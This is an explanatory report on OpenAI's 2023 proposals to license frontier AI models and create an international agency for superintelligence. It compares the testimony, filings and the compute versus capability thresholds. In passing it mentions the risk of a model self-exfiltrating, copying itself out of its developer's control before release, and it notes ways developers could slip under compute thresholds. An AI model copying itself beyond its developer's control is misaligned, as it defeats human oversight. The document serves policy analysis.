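# What OpenAI proposed in 2023: licenses for frontier AI models and an international agency for superintelligence

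## The 2023 documents and how much weight each carries

In May and June 2023 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, asked the United States government to license the most capable artificial intelligence models. Its leaders also wrote that a much more powerful kind of AI, which they called superintelligence, would probably need an international authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programs to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. The proposal is spread across Senate testimony, a blog post, a filing to a federal agency and written answers to senators, and the wording differs between them.

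The requests came at a time of sudden public attention to AI. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4, then its most advanced model, in March 2023. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2023), wrote that no one had heard of ChatGPT six months earlier and that it was now a household name. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated March 22 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter had more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk, when Kahn (2023) reported on it a week later, and 27,565 by May 5.

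Altman did not want a pause. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record of his hearing, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he told Senator Josh Hawley that the letter had the wrong frame, and that what mattered was audits, adversarial testing and safety standards that a model must pass before training. He added that OpenAI was not then training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months. He also told Senator Cory Booker that few companies would ever have the resources to train "the true frontier models". In written answers the following month, *Questions for the Record* (2023), Altman named Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft as examples of other frontier laboratories. The rules under discussion therefore concerned very few firms, including OpenAI.

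A foundation model is a model trained on broad data that can be adapted to many tasks; GPT-4 is an example. A frontier model is a foundation model that matches or exceeds the best capability reached so far, so a model at the frontier one year may be ordinary a few years later. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). It is relevant to regulation because a government could use it to identify the largest training runs.

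Three of the policy terms are easy to confuse. A developer needs a license to build or release a model, and the authority that grants licenses can refuse or revoke one. Registration only requires a developer to tell the government about a model or a training run, and the developer can proceed without waiting for an answer. An independent audit is a check by experts from outside both the company and the regulator. It can't block a model by itself, but a licensing authority might require one before granting a license.

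### From May 16 to June 22

Two of the five documents date from the morning of May 16, when Altman appeared before the Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. He appeared alongside Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University and a well-known critic of current AI. Senator Richard Blumenthal, the chair, described the hearing as the first in a series "intended to write the rules of AI". Altman submitted a written statement, gave a much shorter opening speech, and then took questions under oath in a session that ran nearly three hours.

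Most of the written statement is about OpenAI's products and its own safety work. The policy requests fill part of one paragraph near the end. OpenAI's web copy is headed "Submitted: June 22, 2023", but the text is plainly from May. Altman mentions discussing AI with the president "earlier this month", and several endnotes give access dates of May 14 or 15. June 22 is the date of his later written answers to senators, which the same web page links to, and this probably explains the heading. Readers who rely on that date will mistake OpenAI's first formal statement for its last.

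There are errors in the press transcript where many readers in 2023 would have found Altman's spoken answers. It appeared on the day of the hearing, and Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*, warned that it was a rush version and that readers should check quotations against the video. Where Altman proposed testing whether a model can "self-exfiltrate" (copy itself out of its developer's control), the press version has "sell the exfiltrate". It also garbles his sentence about auditors who can say whether a model "is or isn't in compliance", and it attributes his whole reply about the six-month pause, including the part about when to train GPT-5, to Senator Hawley. The official record, which the government printed in 2024, has all three passages right, so it is the better source for anything Altman said aloud.

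On May 22, six days after the hearing, OpenAI published *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), a blog post by Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. They wrote it for the general public and described it as "our initial thinking". No official procedure required the post or followed from it. The Senate had mostly discussed current systems and the models that would come after them, whereas the post concerns AI "dramatically more capable than even AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever thought it conceivable that AI would exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years.

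The fourth document, *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023), is OpenAI's response to a request from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). NTIA is the part of the Commerce Department that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy. In April it had asked the public how to hold AI developers to account, in its *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023). OpenAI filed on June 12, the day of the deadline, as a company and with no individual author named. Its comment was one of roughly 1,447 by NTIA's count (2023), and the agency planned to use them in a report with policy recommendations. In that announcement, NTIA compared audits of AI systems to financial audits, which give outsiders a reason to trust a company's accounts. NTIA was gathering advice, so OpenAI was not applying for anything or commenting on a draft rule.

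The written answers of June 22 came last. After a hearing, senators may send witnesses further questions, and the committee prints the replies as part of the record. John Kennedy, Thom Tillis, Richard Durbin and Blumenthal did so here. Altman replied under his own name and title but wrote almost throughout as "we". On licensing, he gave Kennedy and Durbin identical paragraphs, and much of that text had already appeared in the NTIA filing ten days earlier, so the two June documents are closer to a single statement than to two separate confirmations.

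### Answers, opinions and filings

Testifying under oath obliges a witness to tell the truth. That matters a good deal for factual claims, such as how long OpenAI tested GPT-4 before release, but it does not turn a policy idea into a promise. The hearing also gave little opportunity for careful wording, because each senator had seven minutes and several interrupted.

Senator Lindsey Graham asked Altman whether tools like OpenAI's should be licensed. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, Altman replies "Yes. We've been calling for this" and begins "We think any" before Graham moves on, so he endorsed licensing without saying what it should cover. Graham then described an agency that could issue and revoke licenses, and Altman agreed. That design was Graham's, but Altman gave a fuller version in his own words when Senator Kennedy invited the witnesses to speculate about what they would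 do as "queen or king for a day". When Altman explained to Senator Mazie Hirono why a licensing scheme was necessary, he presented this as his own view ("I personally think"). When Senator Jon Ossoff asked which capabilities should bring a model under the rules, Altman asked to reply later rather than "off the cuff", and gave two examples only after Ossoff assured him that they were not making law.

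The spoken answers still carry weight because they contain the most specific proposals of the period, and because Altman, the head of the company, was speaking in public on a subject he had come to discuss. But they are better evidence of what he was willing to endorse that morning than of what OpenAI had settled on as a company.

In his prepared opening speech, Altman said that the government "might consider" a combination of licensing and testing requirements. In his written statement for the same hearing, he said that it "should consider" a combination of "licensing or registration requirements". The written verb is firmer, but the request is looser, because on a natural reading registration alone would satisfy it. In both texts, Altman asked the government only to consider such requirements, so it could have rejected them after consideration and still done what he asked.

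In June, OpenAI told NTIA that it supported "the development of registration and licensing requirements" for future generations of the most capable foundation models. This is a company position, and the strongest wording in any of the prepared texts. However, OpenAI was backing the development of requirements, without a draft to endorse, for models that did not yet exist. A few lines later it used weaker wording, saying that developers "could be required" to obtain a license and that it "could be appropriate to consider" registration of training runs.

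The blog post also mixes tentative and firm language. Its best-known sentence begins with a forecast qualified three times, that "we are likely to eventually need something like an IAEA". In the second half, OpenAI writes without those qualifications that any effort above a certain threshold "will need to be subject to an international authority". Quoting only one half can make OpenAI sound more tentative or more resolute than it does in the full sentence.

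The table below compares the five documents on each element of the proposal. "Yes" means that Altman or OpenAI asked for the element or endorsed it, however mildly.

| Element | May 16, written statement | May 16, spoken | May 22, blog post | June 12, NTIA filing | June 22, written answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| License | Yes, or registration | Yes | Mentioned in passing | Yes | Yes |
| Registration | Yes, or a license | No | No | Yes | Yes |
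| New US agency | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Basis for the threshold | Capability | Either; capability preferred | Capability or compute | Capability, with compute as a promising basis | Capability, definition left open |
| Safety tests or risk assessments | Yes | Yes | Yes | Possible license condition | Possible license condition |
| Independent audits | External validation | Yes | Yes | Open question | No |
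| Room for smaller developers | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes | In general terms | Open question |
| International body | To be examined | Yes, in some form | Yes | No | No |

The row for a new US agency shows the most uneven support. Many people would now name that idea first if asked what Altman told the Senate, but it comes entirely from his spoken answers. In his written statement, he asked only for a flexible "governance regime" and for processes that would bring together many kinds of experts to update the standards. Support for independent audits also varies, since Altman said in May that he "would require" them, but OpenAI later told NTIA that much about them remained unsettled.

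A "No" does not necessarily mean that OpenAI had retreated from a proposal. NTIA had asked about accountability policy in the United States, so the absence of an international body from that filing means little. The omissions in Altman's June 22 answers are harder to explain this way. Durbin had asked which regulations he supported, and Altman mentioned neither an agency nor an international authority, though either would have fitted the reply. But he did not withdraw either proposal, and a company that reuses a paragraph from an earlier filing may leave out whatever that filing lacked.

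None of the five documents committed OpenAI to holding the same view later. Altman next testified to Congress in May 2025, at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing about competition with China. Fortune (2025) reported that he stressed that ill-considered regulation must not slow American AI. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, described a notable shift in posture.

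## The license and the agency that would grant it

Taken together, the documents of May and June 2023 describe a licensing scheme with five steps. A developer reports a planned training run, obtains a license, meets its conditions, releases the model, and can lose the license for breaking the rules. No single document contains all five. The NTIA filing doesn't cover losing a license, and Altman's answer to Senator Kennedy, his fullest spoken account of the scheme, leaves out reporting a training run.

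### From the training run to the loss of the license

The reporting step comes from the NTIA filing, where OpenAI suggested the government might consider disclosure and registration for "training processes that are expected to produce highly capable foundation models". A developer would therefore report a model before it existed, based on what it expected the training to produce. OpenAI hoped this would show policymakers enough about frontier models to design effective rules and act before the next models arrived. It also insisted that the information be kept secure, reasonably, since the register would hold details of several companies' most valuable projects. Ten days later, Altman told senators that OpenAI supported "registration, disclosure, and licensing requirements". He left out the sentence about training runs, so the senators could not tell from his answers what a developer would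 have to disclose, or when.

The wording on the license itself varies from text to text.

| Text | What would need a license | Who would grant it | Could the holder lose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written statement, May 16 | Development and release, unless the government chose registration instead | No body named | Not mentioned |
| Opening speech, May 16 | Development and release | No body named | Not mentioned |
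| Answer to Kennedy, May 16 | "Any effort" above a certain line | A new agency | Yes |
| NTIA filing, June 12 | Creating a model, and perhaps providing the computing power for it | No body named | Not mentioned |
| Written answers, June 22 | The most capable future models, at an unstated stage | No body named | Not mentioned |

A license to develop a model and a license to release one would work differently. Before training there is no model to test, so the regulator would have to judge the developer's plans, security and record with earlier models, and estimate what the new one will be able to do. A release decision is easier to base on evidence because the regulator can look at test results, but it comes too late for some of the dangers Altman described at the hearing. If a model can copy itself out of its developer's control, it may do so before the developer applies to release it. Altman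 seems to have wanted both checks, since he also told Senator Hawley that there should be standards to pass before training.

It is also unclear whether a license would cover a company, a project or a single model. In both June texts, OpenAI compared AI to air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking, but licenses in these industries differ in scope. A banking license covers a whole firm, a reactor license one plant, and a drug approval one product. Altman's phrase to Kennedy, "any effort", sounds like a project. Revocation would be more severe with a company-wide license, because a developer that lost it might have to close, while one that lost permission for a single model could go on selling its others.

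OpenAI suggested that the license require risk assessments before deployment and "state-of-the-art security and deployment safeguards". It said many of the other practices NTIA was considering might also serve as conditions. Altman put more weight on tests and independent audits in his spoken answer to Kennedy. He wanted a wide group of experts to write the standards behind the licenses, so the agency that granted licenses would not necessarily write those standards itself. Under that plan, the agency would enforce rules that other people, presumably including the frontier companies, had helped to draft.

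Altman told Kennedy that a model should have to pass specific tests before deployment. He did not explain whether the developer would then need a second approval or could release the model under the license it already held. When Senator Ossoff asked whether the law should forbid a dangerous capability or only its use, Altman said he wanted limits on what a deployed model is capable of and on "what it actually does, too". A developer could then presumably violate its license because of how a model behaved after release, even if the model had passed every test.

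Altman mentioned revoking licenses only in his spoken answers. The closest he came in his written statement was to ask for "incentives for full compliance", without naming any. Revocation would have been easy to carry out for OpenAI's own products. The company kept its most powerful models on its own systems and shared their trained parameters only with Microsoft, so it could have switched off public access. Nobody can switch off access to a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

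In its NTIA filing, OpenAI also suggested licensing computing providers, the companies that rent out the data centers where developers train models. It called this potentially "a powerful complementary tool for enforcement". The idea does not appear in Altman's testimony or his June answers, and OpenAI gave it only one sentence in the filing. It might work because a developer trying to avoid the regulator would still need somewhere to train, and a provider that could lose its own license would have a strong reason to check that a customer held one before a very large training run. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, also supplied its supercomputers, so the addition would have required Microsoft to hold a license too.

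### The proposal for a new agency

Altman proposed a new US agency only in speech, so a government could have met every written request by giving the work to an existing department. His support for an agency was uneven even at the hearing. He put the agency first in his answer to Kennedy, but near the end he told Senator Booker that startups and research should be protected "whatever new agencies may or may not happen".

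The idea first came up in detail when Senator Graham questioned Altman. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, Graham listed statutes, lawsuits and agencies as three ways to protect people from a dangerous product. He gave the example of nuclear power, where the Nuclear Regulatory Commission controls how companies build plants and requires a license. Altman agreed that AI tools should need a license too. Graham asked whether the best way to do this was an agency "more nimble and smarter than Congress", and Altman replied that OpenAI would be enthusiastic. When Graham asked why a company would be so willing, Altman said that OpenAI had been clear about the technology's downsides as well as its benefits. Graham said that a company would behave better if it "could actually be taken out of business", and Altman agreed that an agency should clearly have this power.

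Senator Peter Welch returned to the comparison with reactors later in the session, and Altman called it "a great analogy". It works well for the principle that permission comes before construction, but less well for what the regulator would examine. Engineers can study a reactor's design and work out how it might fail before it is built, while developers often learn what a large model can do only after they have trained it.

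Senator Hirono asked Altman whether he had in mind something like the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, or the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses broadcasters. Altman answered that licensing was for much more powerful future systems, but did not say which existing agency the new one should resemble. Marcus preferred something like the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), where a company has to make a safety case (an argument that a product's benefits outweigh its harms) and outside scientists review it. He also wanted a cabinet-level organization with authority to recall products after release. Marcus wanted review to come at a later stage than Altman did. He thought research should continue, and was mainly concerned with products that reach something like 100 million people without external review.

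IBM was the only company at the hearing to object. Montgomery asked for what she called precision regulation, with rules for particular uses of AI, the strictest for the riskiest uses, and none for the underlying technology. When Graham asked whether there should be an agency, she said "I don't think so", although she conceded that some AI tools might need a license. She later explained to Senator Chris Coons that existing regulators already had authority in their own fields, and that waiting for a new body could delay action on present harms. Coons replied that those regulators lacked both money and legal powers, and she agreed. When Booker later asked whether she could imagine a need for a specialized agency, she answered "Oh, absolutely". He then asked if Congress should design one. She said yes, but when she described what she was agreeing to, she mentioned only skills, resources and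 rules on uses. IBM's position had softened, though probably by less than her "absolutely" suggests.

Altman argued for a central authority to regulate AI, while IBM argued for relying on existing ones. The choice depends on whether the danger lies in a model or in what people do with it. If a bank uses AI to discriminate against borrowers, a banking regulator can deal with it. Hirono doubted that this approach would work for general-purpose models, because the same tool can write a joke for one user and material for election fraud for the next. A model that helps someone design a pathogen doesn't clearly fall under any sector's regulator. For harms of that kind, Altman's case was stronger than IBM's. But OpenAI's NTIA filing was closer to IBM's position than the hearing implied. In it, OpenAI called efforts in fields like medicine, education and employment "a critical part of the AI accountability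 landscape", and expected some rules to apply across all fields and others to only one.

Senator Blumenthal, who had been Connecticut's attorney general for 20 years and had spent most of his career in enforcement, was sympathetic to a new agency. But he warned the witnesses that if ten new agencies were created without resources, "you guys will run circles around them". He meant scientific expertise as well as money, and he thought the companies' scientists would be harder to keep up with than their models. He said he could think of five failures for every success in government regulation, and he named the FDA and the IAEA among the agencies with such records. An agency that relies on companies for its experts may also find it hard to stay independent of them. There was a small example of this earlier in the hearing, when Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the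 rules. Altman said he loved his current job, and offered to recommend other people.

None of the witnesses answered Blumenthal directly, because he went straight on to a question about privacy. Marcus soon returned to enforcement and argued that the government needed staff who could inspect models and training data and run their own tests. That would help with the information gap, but it leaves open how a public agency would hire people the frontier companies also wanted.

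### Senator Hawley's alternative

Hawley doubted that a well-funded agency would do much better. He thought that agencies usually end up controlled by the industries they are supposed to watch, a problem known as regulatory capture, and that this had been the American experience for a century. Marcus had raised the same danger with Welch a little earlier, but Hawley drew a different conclusion and asked, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" Congress could create a federal right of action, which is a right to sue under a particular law, so that anyone harmed by generative AI could bring a claim alone or in a class action. His examples were people who had received false medical or election information.

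Altman seemed puzzled, and asked whether people couldn't already sue OpenAI. Hawley replied that no federal law guaranteed them the right to sue over this technology. Altman then said that clearer laws on the subject would "definitely" be good. Marcus objected that a lawsuit can take a decade or more and that existing law has gaps. He said it was unclear, for instance, how a court would handle billions of pieces of misinformation from a single source. Hawley answered that the threat of litigation changes companies' behavior long before any verdict, and asked how IBM would like a $100 billion lawsuit. Montgomery had argued for a duty of reasonable care, which Blumenthal thought fitted well with Hawley's proposal. She added that a company that discriminates in hiring or lending is already responsible, whether an AI tool or a person made the decision.

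Lawsuits have an advantage over licenses because they need no new agency or staff of government scientists. They work best when a victim can identify the harm and a company can pay for it. That may be true of false medical advice, but it would not be true of a pandemic that began with an AI-designed pathogen, since the damage could exceed everything the developer owned and a verdict would come too late for the people who died. Hawley's objection to agencies is therefore stronger for the everyday harms he listed than for the extreme ones that Altman wanted a license to prevent.

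The two approaches are also compatible, and Marcus said he did not want to rule out litigation. When Durbin asked in June what a liability framework should contain, Altman answered that AI services, companies that build on them, and users should share responsibility according to the choices each controls. A court might ask whether the developer had stated which uses it allowed and built reasonable safeguards, and whether the user had deliberately got around them. Altman warned that overly strict liability would push companies to restrict what their models can do, and that lax liability would let them profit while harming society. He did not connect any of this to licensing. A developer with a license might argue in court that the government had approved its model, and Hawley's plaintiffs could have a much weaker case if courts accepted that defense.

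### A fuller design from July 2023

A more developed version of the scheme appeared within weeks in *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), which set out how a government might regulate models that could pose severe risks to public safety. Four of the paper's 24 authors gave OpenAI as an affiliation, and two of them, Jade Leung and Cullen O'Keefe, were among its main contributors. Others came from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, universities and policy institutes. According to a note on the first page, the authors and their employers did not necessarily endorse every claim. The paper is good evidence of what some OpenAI staff were thinking in mid-2023, but it was not company policy.

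Anderljung and colleagues started with the regulator's need for information. Companies could disclose it voluntarily at first. The government could then make reporting compulsory, order audits, and protect whistleblowers who raise safety concerns. To address the security problem, which OpenAI had only mentioned, they said a regulator should collect only the information it clearly needs, keep it for a limited time, and show it to few people.

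They described increasingly strict ways to secure compliance. The mildest is voluntary certification, which they expected to be insufficient for frontier models. Beyond that, a government could make safety standards mandatory and empower a supervisory authority to punish violations. The authority could inspect sites, demand documents and require companies to report serious accidents. It could also publish the names of offenders, as financial regulators do, and impose fines. In the worst cases, it could shut a company out of the market or revoke its license. Their example is a developer that repeatedly releases models useful to cybercriminals, causes billions of dollars in damage, and ignores explicit instructions from the regulator.

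Licensing is the strictest option. Anderljung and colleagues thought it better than penalties in one respect, because it lets the government act before a violation rather than after one. But they thought it was probably justified only for the riskiest activities, where there is evidence of a sufficient chance of large-scale harm and other methods look inadequate. They suggested requiring a license to deploy a model widely, and only "potentially to develop it as well", whereas OpenAI's NTIA filing had suggested a license to create a model.

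This plan is more cautious than the one Altman gave Kennedy, and in some ways more practical. A government could begin with standards and reporting immediately and add licenses if they proved necessary, so it would learn about the industry before deciding whom to refuse. But an incremental approach depends on regulators moving quickly enough. Anderljung and colleagues warned about moving too slowly as well as about overregulation. They took no position on whether the supervisory authority should be a new agency or an existing one, though they called this "a very important question".

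### What nobody specified

OpenAI told NTIA in June that "many open questions" remained about its proposal. Altman gave two examples in his written answers: how to define the models that would need a license, and how to avoid burdening smaller firms. Both concern which companies the rules would cover. OpenAI said much less about how the licensing process would work for those companies.

Neither Altman's testimony nor the June documents mention any penalty short of losing the license. A regulator that can only revoke licenses may hesitate to do so to a company with millions of customers, which is one reason the fines and public warnings in *Frontier AI Regulation* matter. Nobody proposed license fees, which could have helped pay for the expertise that Blumenthal thought an agency would lack. There was also no deadline for the regulator's decision, so an agency could hold up a training run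 indefinitely by failing to reply. For that developer, the result would be much like the pause that Altman had rejected. Nobody said how a company could appeal a refusal, or whether it could keep operating in the meantime.

The legal basis was just as vague. Graham and Altman spoke as if Congress would pass a new law, but neither described what it would contain or considered whether an existing agency already had some of the necessary powers. Welch, who came closest to a concrete answer, planned to reintroduce a bill for a digital commission that would have covered social media as well as AI. He compared it to the bodies Congress had created to regulate railroads and Wall Street, but even he thought its powers still had to be "defined and circumscribed".

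### Licensing since 2023

Congress has not passed a licensing law. Altman testified to the Senate in May 2025 against requiring government approval for releases. In September 2026, he said that after his first testimony he had expected Congress to create a basic framework for advanced AI, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*. By then the Trump administration was reviewing some models before release under a voluntary arrangement, and OpenAI had submitted its Astra model.

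*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published on December 4, describes three bills now before Congress that would go further. Each would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the closest to what Altman described in 2023, because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies and let officials limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

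## Where the line would be drawn: compute or capability

Altman wanted the government to license only the most capable models, so any law would have to define them. At the hearing, Senator Jon Ossoff pointed out that a statute needs a section on what it covers, and he invited Altman to "take a stab at it". According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, Altman answered that the easiest way would be a compute threshold, which would require a license for every model trained with more than a certain amount of compute. He wasn't sure this was the best way, and he preferred a capability threshold, which would cover any model able to do certain things. He thought it would be harder to apply but more accurate.

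OpenAI used another test in its June NTIA filing, where it suggested a license for models "likely to prove more capable than models previously shown to be safe". This test is relative because the line rises whenever somebody shows a more capable model to be safe. The exact definition was still open when Altman repeated the wording to senators ten days later.

OpenAI did not give a number for any of these tests. In its May post on superintelligence, it wrote of a "capability (or resources like compute) threshold", which leaves open whether to measure capability or resources.

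The tests also differ in timing. A license to create a model has to come before training, and a regulator could apply only the compute test that early.

### Counting operations

To apply a compute threshold, a regulator needs to know how many parameters (the values that training sets) a planned model has and how many tokens (words or pieces of words) are in its training text, counting repeats. For models like GPT-4, training compute is roughly six times the product of these two numbers. The model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to process each token. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more per parameter.

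GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens:

6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3 × 10²³ FLOP

OpenAI has never published how much compute it used to train GPT-4. Outside estimates are around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly 60 times as much as GPT-3. The US government adopted the best-known regulatory threshold, 10²⁶ FLOP, for a reporting rule in October 2023. That is about five times the estimate for GPT-4 and more than 300 times the figure for GPT-3.

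A law would still have to settle some details. Some models use only part of their network for each token, so the formula applies to the active parameters, which may be a small fraction of the total. Developers may also train a model in several stages, and a rule that counted only the first would encourage them to move work into later stages.

Once training starts, a regulator could check the developer's figure against its hardware. Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for training AI in 2023, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision developers normally use. At 40 percent of that speed, 25,000 of these chips need about 116 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer would struggle to hide a project of that size from the companies that sell it chips and electricity. In its May post, OpenAI said that tracking compute and energy use "could go a long way" toward making oversight practical.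 In the NTIA filing, it called the unusual scale of its own computing resources a "promising basis" for extra obligations on companies like itself.

Lawyers and researchers who defend compute thresholds value them as an easy, if imperfect, way to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) concedes many of the criticisms, but argues that legislators use the thresholds mainly for this reason. OpenAI's other two tests would require a forecast to identify such systems in advance.

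### Why the line has to move

Altman told Ossoff that a compute threshold would have to change and "could go up or down". It would go down as developers found more efficient algorithms, because they could reach the same capability with less compute.

The size of this effect depends on how fast efficiency improves. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates the gain at about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 216 (6³) times less in three years. That is about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, or roughly one and a half times what OpenAI used for GPT-3. A threshold still set at 10²⁶ FLOP would then be more than 200 times too high to cover the dangerous capability it was meant for.

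Other estimates vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of roughly twofold to sixfold a year, and Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from threefold to 60-fold. The table below shows how much compute the same capability would take at four of these rates, starting from 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Efficiency gain per year | After one year | After two years | After three years |
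|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²² | 4.6 × 10²⁰ |

The compute threshold would have to fall by almost 90% in three years even at the slowest rate. It would fall to a level that many universities and small companies could afford at the fastest rate.

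These figures may exaggerate how quickly small training runs become dangerous. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 percent of its estimated efficiency gains, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes. One was the switch from an older kind of neural network to the transformer, the design behind GPT models. The other was a better balance between model size and training data. Both help more in large training runs than in small ones, so a developer with little compute would gain less than the average rate suggests, and progress could slow if the largest runs stopped growing.

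The compute threshold might also have to rise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. A regulator that started at 10²⁶ FLOP would have to raise its threshold to about 10²⁸ after three years to license only the largest training runs, but lower it to about 5 × 10²³ to license every model with a particular dangerous ability. The two thresholds would then differ by a factor of 27,000.

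Altman's "up or down" allows the line to be raised or lowered, and OpenAI had reasons to want each. Raising it over time would leave startups and researchers alone, as OpenAI wanted. But OpenAI also wanted to stop models from helping people make biological weapons, and a model that can do so stays just as dangerous when someone else trains a larger one. That goal requires lowering the line, which would eventually reach the small developers Altman wanted to protect. The 2023 documents don't resolve this conflict.

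A falling line also makes enforcement harder. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) combines a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency with a roughly 1.3-fold yearly gain in computing power per dollar. At those rates, the cost of reaching a given capability falls almost fourfold a year, and inspectors have to watch a growing number of ever smaller sites. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from AI, thinks compute-based rules would probably become unworkable if a dangerous model could be trained on a single consumer graphics card. Barnett's plan for restraining AI would therefore restrict both training and research that makes training more efficient. OpenAI never proposed restricting such research, which was a large part of its own work.

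### Capable models below the line

By late 2026 the problem had arisen in practice. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the total includes the reinforcement learning that follows the main stage of training, so Anthropic did not get under the figure by leaving out later stages. Its largest models may still have used more, since Kaplan said only "most".

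Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the same day that relying only on a line at 10²⁶ FLOP could miss capable models, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He cited an incident connected with Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, that the rules did not cover because they relied on that number. Anthropic had called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported a California law, and since June 2026 it has proposed 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expected the lower line to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

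A tenfold cut in the threshold would bring more models under the rules, but if efficiency improves sixfold a year, it would offset only about 15 months of progress. Legislators would then need to cut the threshold again or give a regulator the power to do so. Altman's answer to Ossoff implied some such power, since he expected the number to change, but he did not say who would change it or how often.

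Training compute also leaves out the compute that a model uses when it answers. Newer models can reason at length before they reply, and they often do better with more time. Early in 2025, Caputo argued in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that most planned laws assumed that capability came from larger pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. He thought larger pretraining might be reaching its limits as companies turned to reasoning at the time of use. Pretraining has since sped up again, but the gap in the rules remains. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing compute thresholds and finds that none creates an obligation based on the compute used to run a model, though it still considers the thresholds a useful first screen.

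Developers also have other ways to make a model more capable without training a larger one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, which did better than GPT-4.5 on a range of tests, including one with PhD-level science questions, even though OpenAI probably trained it with less compute. If so, a regulator that judged capability by training compute would have ranked GPT-4.5 above GPT-5.

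A compute threshold also depends on honest reporting. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom all rely on compute figures reported by developers, and none has an independent technical way to verify them. A developer might also avoid a threshold by training a small model on the outputs of a large one (known as distillation), building on an existing model, or dividing the work among several sites. Licensing computing providers, as OpenAI suggested to NTIA, would help most with work divided among sites. It would help less with distillation, because the small model's own training run may use little compute.

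These criticisms weaken the case for using compute to define a dangerous model more than the case for using it to decide which models to examine. If a regulator examines a model that turns out to be harmless, the developer loses some time and money. Failing to examine a capable model is a much more serious error, and Anthropic's figures suggest that a threshold of 10²⁶ now often leads to it. That favors a low threshold with light duties for most developers above it, whereas Altman had described a high one above which systems would "need to be licensed in a very intense way".

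### Testing for a dangerous capability

Under a capability threshold, a regulator would measure the danger itself. Altman gave Ossoff the examples of a model that can "persuade, manipulate, influence a person's behavior or a person's beliefs" and a model that could help create novel biological agents.

Persuasion is a poor threshold as Altman worded it, because GPT-4 arguably met it already. Earlier in the hearing, Senator Hawley had asked about language models that predict public opinion and could help campaigns influence voters. Altman replied that the ability of "these models" to manipulate and persuade was among his greatest concerns, and he mentioned the next year's election. Marcus then cited an unpublished study in which interacting with an opinionated language model changed people's views. Requiring a license for every persuasive model would therefore have covered the product OpenAI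 was already selling, although Altman wanted licenses only for much more powerful systems.

To avoid this, a law would have to say how persuasive a model must be, and compared with what. It might set the line at a model that changes people's minds more often than a skilled human campaigner does in a conversation of the same length. Researchers could test that with volunteers, but the result would depend on the audience, how long the effect lasted, and the subject, such as which phone to buy or whom to vote for.

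The biological example is easier to make precise. "Help" is also a loose word, since textbooks and search engines help too, so the useful comparison is between what people can do with and without the model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that OpenAI co-founded in 2023, describes a test in which novices, some with access to the model and some without, try to carry out a simulation of the main steps of a biological attack. The testers measure how much access raises the success rate. Some developers have published safety frameworks that name such capabilities in advance, for instance helping people with basic technical training to create and deploy a biological weapon. That wording specifies who receives the help and what they could do with it, which Altman's version did not. Legislators would still have to decide how large an increase in success is too much.

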